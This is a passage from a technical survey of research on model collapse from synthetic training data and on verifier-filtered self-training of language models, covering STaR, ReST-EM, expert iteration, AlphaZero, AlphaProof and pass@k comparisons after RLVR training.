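Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that most earlier studies discarded old data each round, whereas developers usually keep it and add more. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Each round, they sampled a new dataset as large as the original and trained a fresh model, either on the new data alone or on the new data plus all the earlier data.

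They also analysed a loop of linear regressions, in which each model learns from labels that the previous one generated. If each round has T examples with d inputs and noise of variance σ², the first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). The table gives later models' expected errors as multiples of this value. The language-model column gives the 9-million-weight model's loss, a measure of prediction error, in the fourth round. Its loss in the first round was 1.82.

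| Training data each round | Language model's loss in round 4 | Regression error after n rounds | Regression error at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data only | 2.39 | n | 100 |
| Newest generated data only, in growing amounts | 2.18 | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all generated data so far | 1.74 | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

When the data accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up a fraction 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore moves the fitted model only 1/i as far as it would alone, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. According to Xu and colleagues, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result from linear regression to exponential families, a broad class of statistical models.

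Keeping the original data prevents runaway decline but doesn't improve the model. In the regression loop, the error still rises by up to 64%. The language model's loss fell slightly, but the runs that accumulated data also trained for more steps because their datasets kept growing. With image generators, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and that details such as glasses gradually disappeared from generated faces.

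A recipient may not have the provider's training data, but it can get human-written text elsewhere and mix it in. How much it needs depends on the setting. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that, in a simple statistical model of language, training on generated data alone always leads to collapse. They find that a developer who adds real data still has to choose the amount of generated data carefully. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a harsher mixture on language models of about a billion weights. At each stage they regenerated all the earlier text with the latest model and added a batch of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

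### How a small share of generated data can hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds incompatible with this: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, the model can collapse. They too study linear regression. Real examples follow one rule, with weights w₁, and synthetic examples follow a slightly different rule, with weights w₂. The learner fits a single rule to the whole mixture. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, then with enough data the learner arrives at

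w₁ + p(w₂ − w₁).

Its error is p times the difference between the two rules' predictions. If D is the average squared difference between those predictions, the learner's squared error can't fall below p²D, however much data it gets.

At p = 1%, this floor is one ten-thousandth of D. Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse because more data no longer helps, whereas with real data alone the error would keep falling towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), a later summary of this research, gives the share as 0.1% instead of 1%. Any fixed share of flawed data produces a floor, so neither figure is a threshold, but a smaller share produces a much lower floor.

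An error floor can be well below the error that a recipient started with. Suppose a recipient's real data alone would give an error of 1, and it adds nine synthetic examples for every real one from an independent generator with D = 0.5. The tenfold increase in data cuts the error from noise to 0.1, and the mismatch adds 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.4, for a total of about 0.5. If the recipient collects more of both kinds of data in the same proportions, the error will never fall below about 0.4. By the definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, this model has collapsed, even though its error is about half what the real data alone would give.

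The results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues are consistent with those of Dohmatob and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about the generator. In the accumulating loop, the generator differs from the truth only because of sampling noise, so larger samples make it more accurate. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the difference stays fixed as the dataset grows, as it would if the generator had a flaw that more sampling couldn't fix. In the main experiment of Shumailov and colleagues, later generations never see the original data, so errors build up uncorrected.

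Dohmatob and colleagues show that giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless that weight eventually goes to zero. They also find that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Their analysis covers mixtures of real and unfiltered synthetic data.

### When selection restores performance

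*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies filtering for a classifier that learns from yes-or-no labels with random errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes that paper's main result as a sharp transition from complete failure to perfect accuracy. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), where the transition happens depends on how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect labels.

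A simple case shows why the change is so sudden. If 51% of the kept labels are right and the errors are random, a learner with enough examples can follow the majority and be right almost every time, but if only 49% are right, the majority is wrong. A verifier can raise the share of correct labels from below half to above it. For example, if a generator gets 70% of labels wrong, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, 89% of the kept labels are correct.

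More examples won't outvote repeatable errors, like those in the earlier test-suite example. Yi and colleagues therefore study a verifier whose judgement is consistently off. The true rule in their model is a set of regression weights θ\*, but the verifier judges examples by its own rule, θ_c. It accepts an example with input x and label y if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. It answers only yes or no. Its bias is the distance between θ_c and θ\*.

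In the first round, filtering reduces the random error that the model inherited from its limited real data, but it adds error from the verifier's bias. The synthetic sample also adds noise, which becomes negligible when the sample is large. So one round improves the model if the verifier is accurate enough and there is plenty of accepted data. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, some of the original error remains after a single round.

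Over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, the expected squared distance between the model and θ_c shrinks by at least a factor of ρ² each round, for some ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.9, twenty rounds remove about 98.5% of the squared distance. The noise also disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges, but it still converges to θ_c.

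The model's final error therefore equals the verifier's bias, so with an unbiased verifier the model reaches the truth. The model ends up better than it began if the verifier's rule is closer to the truth than the starting model is, and worse if the rule is further away. The model can also improve for a few rounds and then decline, because on its way to θ_c it may pass closer to the truth than θ_c is. A recipient with an independent test could stop the loop before the decline.

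In a loop without a verifier, nothing pulls the model in any direction. A larger sample can then only reduce how far it drifts.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then ran 40 rounds in which a second network, the verifier, scored its output and they kept the top 10% for each digit. The best result, measured as a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality deteriorated badly without a verifier, and with weak verifiers it stopped improving early or got worse.

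However, the strong verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. The loop transferred knowledge from the verifier to the generator, so it is not evidence that a generator can reach the same result without outside help. The same applies to the paper's experiment on summarising news with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, where the filter kept the eighth of the generated summaries that best matched human-written ones. Performance improved over the first several of 15 rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, it fluctuated around its starting level and did not collapse.

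### Why a generator has to vary its answers

Sheen and Zhou ask how strict an unbiased verifier should be. In their model, a developer estimates a regression rule with d weights from n real examples, which leaves a typical prediction error of about √(d/n). The estimated rule then generates answers to new questions, with added random noise of size s. This noise plays the role of the randomness in a language model's sampling. The verifier accepts an answer if it is within δ of the true value, and the developer refits the rule to the accepted answers.

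The outcome depends on the relative sizes of the noise, the threshold and the model's own error. The table shows how much of the original squared error remains when the developer updates all the weights, ignoring constant factors and assuming plenty of accepted answers.

| Situation | Original error that remains |
|---|---|
| No verifier | d/n |
| Loose check: √(d/n) < δ | d/n × the smaller of 1 and (δ/s)⁴ |
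| Strict check, very varied answers: δ < √(d/n) < s | d/n × (δ/s)⁴ |
| Strict check, moderately varied answers: δ < s < √(d/n) | d/n × (δ/s)⁴, but with fewer and less representative accepted answers |
| Strict check, nearly identical answers: s < δ < √(d/n) | d/n |

If the noise is much larger than the threshold, the accepted answers are spread almost evenly around the true value, so their average is close to the truth even when the model's best guess is not. If there is almost no noise, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The verifier then accepts answers mainly to questions the model already gets right, and training on them teaches it very little. This matches the finding in the last section that a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves. But too much noise adds sampling error and causes the verifier to reject most of the answers.

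Sheen and Zhou also consider updating only some of the weights, which is common because it takes less compute. Errors in the frozen weights then affect which answers pass the check, and a stricter check can make the final model worse. When the answers vary less than the model's own error, the updated weights can keep an error of roughly the original size, however strict the check is. This could matter to a recipient whose provider allows only limited fine-tuning.

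With full updates and a strict enough check, repeated rounds provably reduce the original error geometrically. But the verifier in the proof compares every answer with the exact truth, and few real tasks have anything like such a verifier.

### What collapse implies for a trailing model

The collapse results don't rule out a trailing model improving itself. The experiments that produced collapse did not check the generated data, so nothing made correct answers more likely to be kept than wrong ones. A recipient running a filtered loop could also keep its starting model, test each new version, and go back to the old one if the new one is worse. A failed round would then waste computing power but not leave the recipient with a damaged model.

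Testing can yield some improvement even when the generated data is unfiltered. In the Gaussian example of Xu and colleagues, one round of retraining with the same sample size has about a 35% chance of moving the estimated mean closer to the true mean by luck. A recipient with a good test could keep the improved versions and discard the rest.

The collapse experiments also use variance and perplexity to measure how well a model reproduces the full range of its original data, which is different from what most people training on generated data want. A model that used to solve a problem one time in fifty and now solves it every time has lost most of its variety on that problem, but it has become more useful.

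A model can still lose variety even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a model uses method A on 99% of its attempts and method B on 1%, and on the training problems A succeeds 50% of the time and B 40%. Training only on correct answers multiplies the odds of B relative to A by 0.8 each round, so after ten rounds the model uses B on only about 0.1% of attempts. If B is the only method that works on some harder problems, solving one of those now takes about ten times as many samples. This happens even though every answer in the training data was correct and the model's accuracy on the training problems rose slightly. Yi and colleagues cite a more general result by Ferbach and colleagues (2024), who found that when people repeatedly select outputs by a reward, the model ends up producing only those with the highest reward, and variety collapses.

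There are ways to reduce this loss. Yi and colleagues selected the best images separately for each digit so that the easy digits would not dominate. A recipient could similarly limit the number of accepted answers per problem, include harder problems from the start, or keep mixing in older data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose that training ignore tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. They report that their models could then train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

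Verifier bias is harder to fix. With a correct answer key or a sound proof checker, the loop converges to the truth, and the served model's ability does not limit accuracy on the problems covered. If the served model is the judge, the loop converges to that model's judgement instead. This can still help if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them, but the gains stop where its judgement fails. Later experiments show that training against self-made rewards can also fail more abruptly. Scores from the same judge will not reveal these failures, because they keep rising as the model being trained learns to agree with the judge. To find out whether the trained model is still improving, the recipient needs a test that does not depend on the served model.

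## Experiments with a reliable verifier: games, proofs and problems with known answers

Since at least 2017, researchers have trained models on their own attempts, checked by verifiers that don't depend on the model, such as the rules of a game, proof checkers and answer keys. In board games, this produced programs far stronger than the ones training started from. Early experiments with language models produced smaller gains, and the reasons for the difference affect how much a recipient could gain from a trailing model.

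### Expert iteration: training on the results of a search

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player places stones to connect their own pair of opposite edges. A fast neural network, the apprentice, assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. A slower program, the expert, uses those probabilities to guide a search through possible continuations. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches for a good move in each one, and a new apprentice is trained to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search in the next round.

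The search simulates thousands of games from the current position, usually 10,000 per move in these experiments. At each position s that it has already explored, it picks the move a with the highest value of

r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s,a)) + w π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1).

n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(s,a) is the number of those that then tried the move, and r(s,a) is the number of those that ended in a win. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is larger for moves that the search has rarely tried. The third adds the apprentice's probability for the move, π(a|s), with a weight w that Anthony and colleagues set to 100. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program plays random moves until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. After the last simulation, it plays the move it tried most often.

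The apprentice's influence fades as results come in. If the apprentice gives a move a probability of 60%, the third term starts at 60 but falls to 0.06 after 999 simulations, equivalent to six extra wins per hundred simulations. The search can therefore reject a move the apprentice favors if that move keeps losing.

Anthony and colleagues measured how much the search adds. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search, which had no network to guide it. On its own, the network was about as good as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the same network won 97% of its games against the plain search. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56% of its games against the original version.

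The new apprentice can improve because it learns from moves that are better than its own. Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much the apprentice can gain in one round. If the search always chose the move the apprentice already rated highest, training on those moves would improve the apprentice very little.

In Anthony and colleagues' longest run, the expert chose nearly eight million moves, and later apprentices without any search beat experts from earlier in the run. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex ran 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. MoHex used theorem-proving techniques that its developers built by hand for Hex, while Anthony and colleagues' program started with only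 the rules. However, they used a 9 × 9 board, smaller than usual for tournaments, and couldn't obtain the stronger MoHex 2.0 for comparison.

### Why the rules of a game work so well as a verifier

DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero, a version of expert iteration for Go. Anthony and colleagues estimated that it used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their Hex program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that could also learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

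AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a set of move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. The program uses both to guide its search and plays a game against itself. The rules then give a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. If π is the share of the search that went to each move, training reduces

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term brings the forecast closer to the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. The third discourages large weights θ.

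Silver and colleagues started from random weights and trained a separate network for each game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

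During those four hours, AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 of a newer type to train the network. As in the language-model training described earlier, most of the hardware produced attempts and only a small part updated the weights.

The rules of a game determine the result exactly, however weak or strong the players are. A program that knows nothing can therefore start learning at once, because even random players sometimes win. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, since both use the same network. Evenly matched players win about equally often, so the results stay close to as informative as they can be, and nobody has to choose suitable problems. Draws weaken the signal at the highest levels of play, particularly in chess, but AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish.

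A language model working through a fixed set of problems has no such opponent, so as it improves, more of the problems become too easy for it to learn much from.

### STaR: learning from reasoning that led to the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, adapted expert iteration to language models. STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no examples of the reasoning needed to reach them. Their method had the model write the reasoning itself:

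1. Show the model a few worked examples, about ten in most cases, followed by a new question. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, keep the reasoning.
3. If the answer is wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model write its reasoning again. Keep the new reasoning if it ends in the correct answer, but remove the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
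4. Fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalisation. For example, one question asks where people put grapes just before checking out, and the options include a mouth, a fruit basket and a grocery cart. If the prompt includes a hint that "grocery cart" is correct, the model only has to explain why people put groceries there before paying. Without this step, the model learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong. The hint also uses more of the answer key than telling the model only that its answer is wrong, which would leave four possible answers to a five-option question.

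They used GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion weights, and tested it on addition, everyday questions from CommonsenseQA, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that take two to eight steps. The table shows accuracy on the last two.

| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
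| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The most informative comparison is with the model fine-tuned to answer directly, which started from the same weights and was trained with the same answer key but no reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, adding reasoning that GPT-J wrote itself to the training data raised accuracy 12.5 percentage points above that model's.

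Zelikman and colleagues also compare the result with that of GPT-3, which is 30 times larger and scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. But GPT-3 was trained to answer directly, so part of STaR's advantage may come from reasoning before answering, which might have helped GPT-3 too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that bootstrapping can make up for a thirtyfold difference in size.

In the addition experiment, one round with rationalisation raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model trained with STaR got 89.5% of one- to five-digit sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written reasoning. Without rationalisation, the STaR model generally remained poor at sums of one length until it was good at shorter ones. This matches the earlier calculation that practice on easier problems can make harder ones learnable.

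Rationalisation helped much less on GSM8K. By the end, only 28.7% of the training problems had contributed any reasoning, and hints accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that. Hints probably added little because knowing the answer to a word problem is not much help in working out the steps.

### Where STaR's loop fails

A model must already produce some correct reasoning before the loop can start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get it started even on addition. AlphaZero could start from random weights because random moves still produce winners, whereas random text almost never contains a correct sum with the steps shown.

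Lucky guesses are a different problem. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing is right a fifth of the time. If a model could work out 20% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 36%, about the same as GPT-J at the start. Of the reasoning it kept, 44% would have led to the right answer by luck. With yes-or-no questions, that share would be 67%. Zelikman and colleagues say they have no solution for tasks this easy to guess.

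STaR still improved on CommonsenseQA, so the filter doesn't have to remove every bad explanation. As in the last section, it matters whether the errors are random or repeatable. If the bad explanations have little in common, the sound ones may influence the trained model more. But an argument that merely restates the question can pass the filter repeatedly, and Zelikman and colleagues found examples of this after training.

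STaR generated one attempt per question, which limits the number of answers that are correct by luck. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied attempts instead of using rationalisation, but this made the model worse. More of its answers were correct despite bad reasoning, and on addition problems its written working eventually became meaningless.

Rationalisation can cause the same problem, since the model knows which answer its reasoning has to reach. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, and they went back to ordinary sampling.

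### ReST-EM: repeating the loop on larger models

Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed ReST-EM, a simpler version of the loop, and tested it on several sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. In the generate step, the model writes many solutions to each problem and a verifier marks them right or wrong. In the improve step, the developer fine-tunes the original model on the correct solutions, then uses the fine-tuned model to generate the next set.

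The name refers to expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method. If p(y|x) is the model's probability of writing solution y to problem x, and r(x,y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the generate step produces samples from

q(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) p(y|x).

The distribution q is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. The improve step fits a new model to q. If each step is exact, alternating between computing q and fitting a model to it can't lower a certain bound on the model's success. But the bound applies to the problems in the training set, so it doesn't show whether the model will do better on new ones.

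Singh and colleagues generated 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems in APPS. They checked the math solutions against an answer key and the programs against test cases. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.

Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, which would make bootstrapping more useful to a recipient as served models improve. But the two models' gains differ by less than one point on each benchmark, and results vary somewhat between runs. For example, training on 4,000 MATH questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. The figures are therefore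 stronger evidence that larger models still benefit than that they benefit more.

Most of the gain came in the first round. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. Accuracy on APPS fell after the first round, even as performance on the training problems kept rising steadily. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were overfitting, or learning solutions to those problems instead of methods that work on others. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, which would explain why overfitting did more harm there.

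Repeating the loop was still better than generating all the samples at once. Singh and colleagues generated three times the usual number of MATH solutions with the starting model and trained on them in one round. Accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds.

They also fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human-written solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and another copy on a correct solution to each that the model had written. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better, perhaps because those solutions were closer to its usual way of writing. A recipient with an answer key may therefore not need to pay experts to write solutions.

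The gains were largest on questions that the starting model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. They were smaller on questions below 25%, as the coverage calculations would suggest. Pass@k improved for every k that Singh and colleagues tested, but the gain was usually largest at k = 1, so it remains unclear whether such training does more than sharpen.

The original model also did better without training when Singh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MATH question and took the most common one. Its accuracy was then 44.0%, higher than the trained model's 41.9% on a single attempt. The trained model reached 48.8% with the same voting method. A recipient with text-only access could therefore get a gain similar to that from training by paying for more samples, without an answer key.

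### How much data to keep in each round

Singh and colleagues used the same number of samples per problem in every round. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should instead keep more data in some rounds than others.

They begin with a model that outputs numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The verifier accepts a number x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), so numbers close to zero are more likely to pass, and κ controls how strict it is. In each round, the developer sets θ to the average of the accepted numbers. If nₜ numbers pass in round t, the new mean is

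θₜ₊₁ = θₜ/a + noise, where a = 1 + σ²/κ².

The noise has a variance of σ²/(a nₜ). Each round divides the existing error by a, including the random error left by earlier rounds. An error made in the first round therefore almost disappears by the end, while one from the last round remains in full. For a fixed total number of accepted samples, the best plan is to increase nₜ in proportion to aᵗ.

If σ equals κ, then a is 2 and the developer should double the data each round. With 1,023 accepted samples over ten rounds, the developer would keep 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The final random variance is then about 30% of what it would be with about 102 samples in every round.

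Yang and colleagues also analyse a broader class of models. They prove that if a developer keeps n₀ samples in every round, the model has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best possible reward by some constant times 1/√n₀, however many rounds are run. If the number of samples increases from round to round, the shortfall can go to zero. In the worst case, a suitable exponential schedule requires no more computation than a constant schedule or one that grows more slowly.

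Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with public weights. Many models may have been trained on GSM8K questions, so they generated new ones from templates, varying details such as names and numbers. They made a standard set and two harder sets with one or two extra clauses per question. As in STaR, a solution passed if its final answer was correct. The exponential schedule kept 2,560 solutions in the first round and doubled that number in each later round.

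| Schedule | Standard questions | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Best constant schedule | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Best linear schedule | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Exponential schedule | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

The exponential schedule did best on all three sets, but by less than two points on two of them. The comparison also favored it somewhat, because Yang and colleagues selected it after testing several exponential settings. In a second experiment, on removing noise from images, the exponential schedule was best at one noise level and a linear schedule was slightly better at the other.

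A better schedule doesn't fix the overfitting that Singh and colleagues observed. The theory assumes that a developer can reduce error by drawing more samples from the model. But if the model has only 2,342 problems, later rounds produce more solutions to the same ones. Templates can generate as many questions as a developer wants, though the questions resemble each other. The test questions here also came from the same kinds of templates as the training questions.

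### AlphaProof and the supply of formal problems

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a formal proof checker with a language model and AlphaZero's method of search and training.

AlphaProof uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Each step in a Lean proof is a tactic, such as simplifying an expression or starting a proof by induction. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, describes proving a theorem as a game in which the moves are tactics and the positions are unfinished proofs. When a tactic splits a statement into several parts that all need proof, the search scores the position by the hardest part.

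Unlike chess, this game needs a new problem each time, and people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the developers produced more Lean problems by fine-tuning Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate them from ordinary language. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted.

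The developers later published the details in a *Nature* article, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. According to a DAIR.AI Academy summary of the article, the translator produced about 80 million Lean statements from about one million problems in ordinary language, with a 60% success rate on a single attempt.

That would be a poor success rate for an answer key, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training. If a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is always even and the translator writes "odd" instead, the statement becomes false and AlphaProof can disprove it. Lean checks the disproof as strictly as any other proof. Many other mistakes produce a different problem, which may be easier or harder than the original.

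Translation errors matter more when someone wants the answer to a particular question, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

AlphaProof also trained during the competition. When it could not solve a problem, it generated variations, trained on the ones it could prove, and continued until it found a full solution to the original. According to the DAIR.AI summary, AlphaProof used hundreds of thousands of variants, and this training added 15 percentage points over search alone.

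The variations serve the same purpose as the easier problems in the earlier calculations. A human doesn't have to write them, and because Lean checks every proof, the model can't make progress by accepting its own mistakes. If the recipient has trainable weights, solving one hard problem would include many updates, which would make using the model harder to distinguish from training it.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. It failed on the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

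Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, so they did not match a silver medallist under the same conditions. Google DeepMind's announcement does not give the number of chips, so the total computation is hard to judge from the times. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights, according to the DAIR.AI summary, half as many as GPT-J, but running so many searches takes far more computation than generating one answer.

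AlphaProof's starting point was also much better than AlphaZero's. It began with a pre-trained language model, drew on a million problems that people had written, and used Gemini to translate them. AlphaProof is good evidence that a model can go well beyond its starting ability with a reliable checker and a large supply of problems, but it doesn't show that a model could do this without such outside material.

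### Formal provers without AlphaProof's search

A recipient might not need to reproduce AlphaProof's search. *Search, Reason or Recombine?* (2025), a talk on formal theorem proving, contrasts that search with models that produce long chains of reasoning and check their own work. It also covers methods between the two, including one in which a model writes a whole proof over several attempts. An ordinary language model could do this by submitting a proof, reading Lean's error messages and trying again.

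A recipient could run such a loop on statements with no known proof, because Lean can check a proof without a reference solution. Developers have since run provers on hundreds of open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and solved some of them. The provers couldn't have copied these proofs from their training data, so formal mathematics is one of the few fields where a model could in principle keep learning from problems that no human or stronger model has solved.

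Success on one kind of problem may not carry over to others, even within mathematics. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### From board games to a trailing language model

The exact verifier is the easiest part of these experiments for a recipient to copy. Lean is public, programs can be run against tests, and numerical answers are easy to compare with a key. Faulty work can still pass tests or match an answer key, though, so a model trained with these checks may learn habits that fail when someone examines the reasoning or uses an unusual input.

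A steady supply of suitable problems is harder to arrange. AlphaZero generated all of the roughly 2.9 billion positions it trained on, counting repeats. A recipient would have to collect problems, write templates or have a model produce variations. It would also need to replace problems as its model learned to solve them, which self-play does automatically. The difference between AlphaProof's 80 million statements and the 2,342 problems in APPS may matter more than the choice of training algorithm.

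Search is also harder to transfer from games to written solutions. In Hex, the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, and a game on a 9 × 9 board ends within 81 moves. A written solution can run to thousands of tokens, many different wordings mean the same thing, and there is usually no reliable way to score a partial solution. STaR and ReST-EM therefore sample complete answers and discard the wrong ones. This filtering is a much weaker expert than a guided tree search because it can only select from what the model already writes.

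Even so, ReST-EM's gains on MATH seem to have flattened because the model was running out of new problems to practise on, not because it lacked better answers to learn from. At that point, a vote among 64 of the trained model's answers was still about seven points more accurate than a single answer, so the model could still produce answers better than its usual ones. With more new problems, it might have improved further.

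A recipient today would also start with a much stronger model than GPT-J or PaLM 2. That model would produce its first correct answers more easily than GPT-2 did, and the recipient could use harder problems from the beginning. The gains could therefore be larger than in these early experiments, and later runs such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero are a better guide to what the loop can do at scale.

Another open question is how far the improvement extends beyond the kind of problem used in training. AlphaZero needed separate training for each game, but a recipient would want training on mathematics or code to improve the model more generally. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that it can. After training on MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model did better on GSM8K. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, it scored higher than every other model in their comparison except GPT-4. It also improved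 somewhat on a broader set of reasoning tasks when it wrote out its reasoning, but not when it answered directly. Most of these tests resemble the training problems, and none involves a long practical job such as running a research project.

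## Experiments on whether training reaches problems the starting model cannot solve

ReST-EM's gains were largest when the model had one attempt at each problem, so they may have come mostly from solutions the starting model could already produce. Researchers have since tested this for RLVR by giving the starting model and the trained model the same large number of attempts at each problem. The starting model should catch up as the number of attempts grows if training only makes existing solutions more likely, but stay behind if training adds new ones.

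### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. They used models that other groups had trained with RLVR, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on all the benchmarks as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American school competition, one trained model was nearly 30 points ahead on one attempt but lost its lead with more attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about nine points ahead of the trained one at 128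 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
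| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On the new problems, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) nearly tripled, but the model could solve about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts. Almost all of the gain came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four, so a recipient who tested the model during training could stop before most of the decline. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms. Three left pass@256 slightly above the starting model's, by at most 0.6 points.

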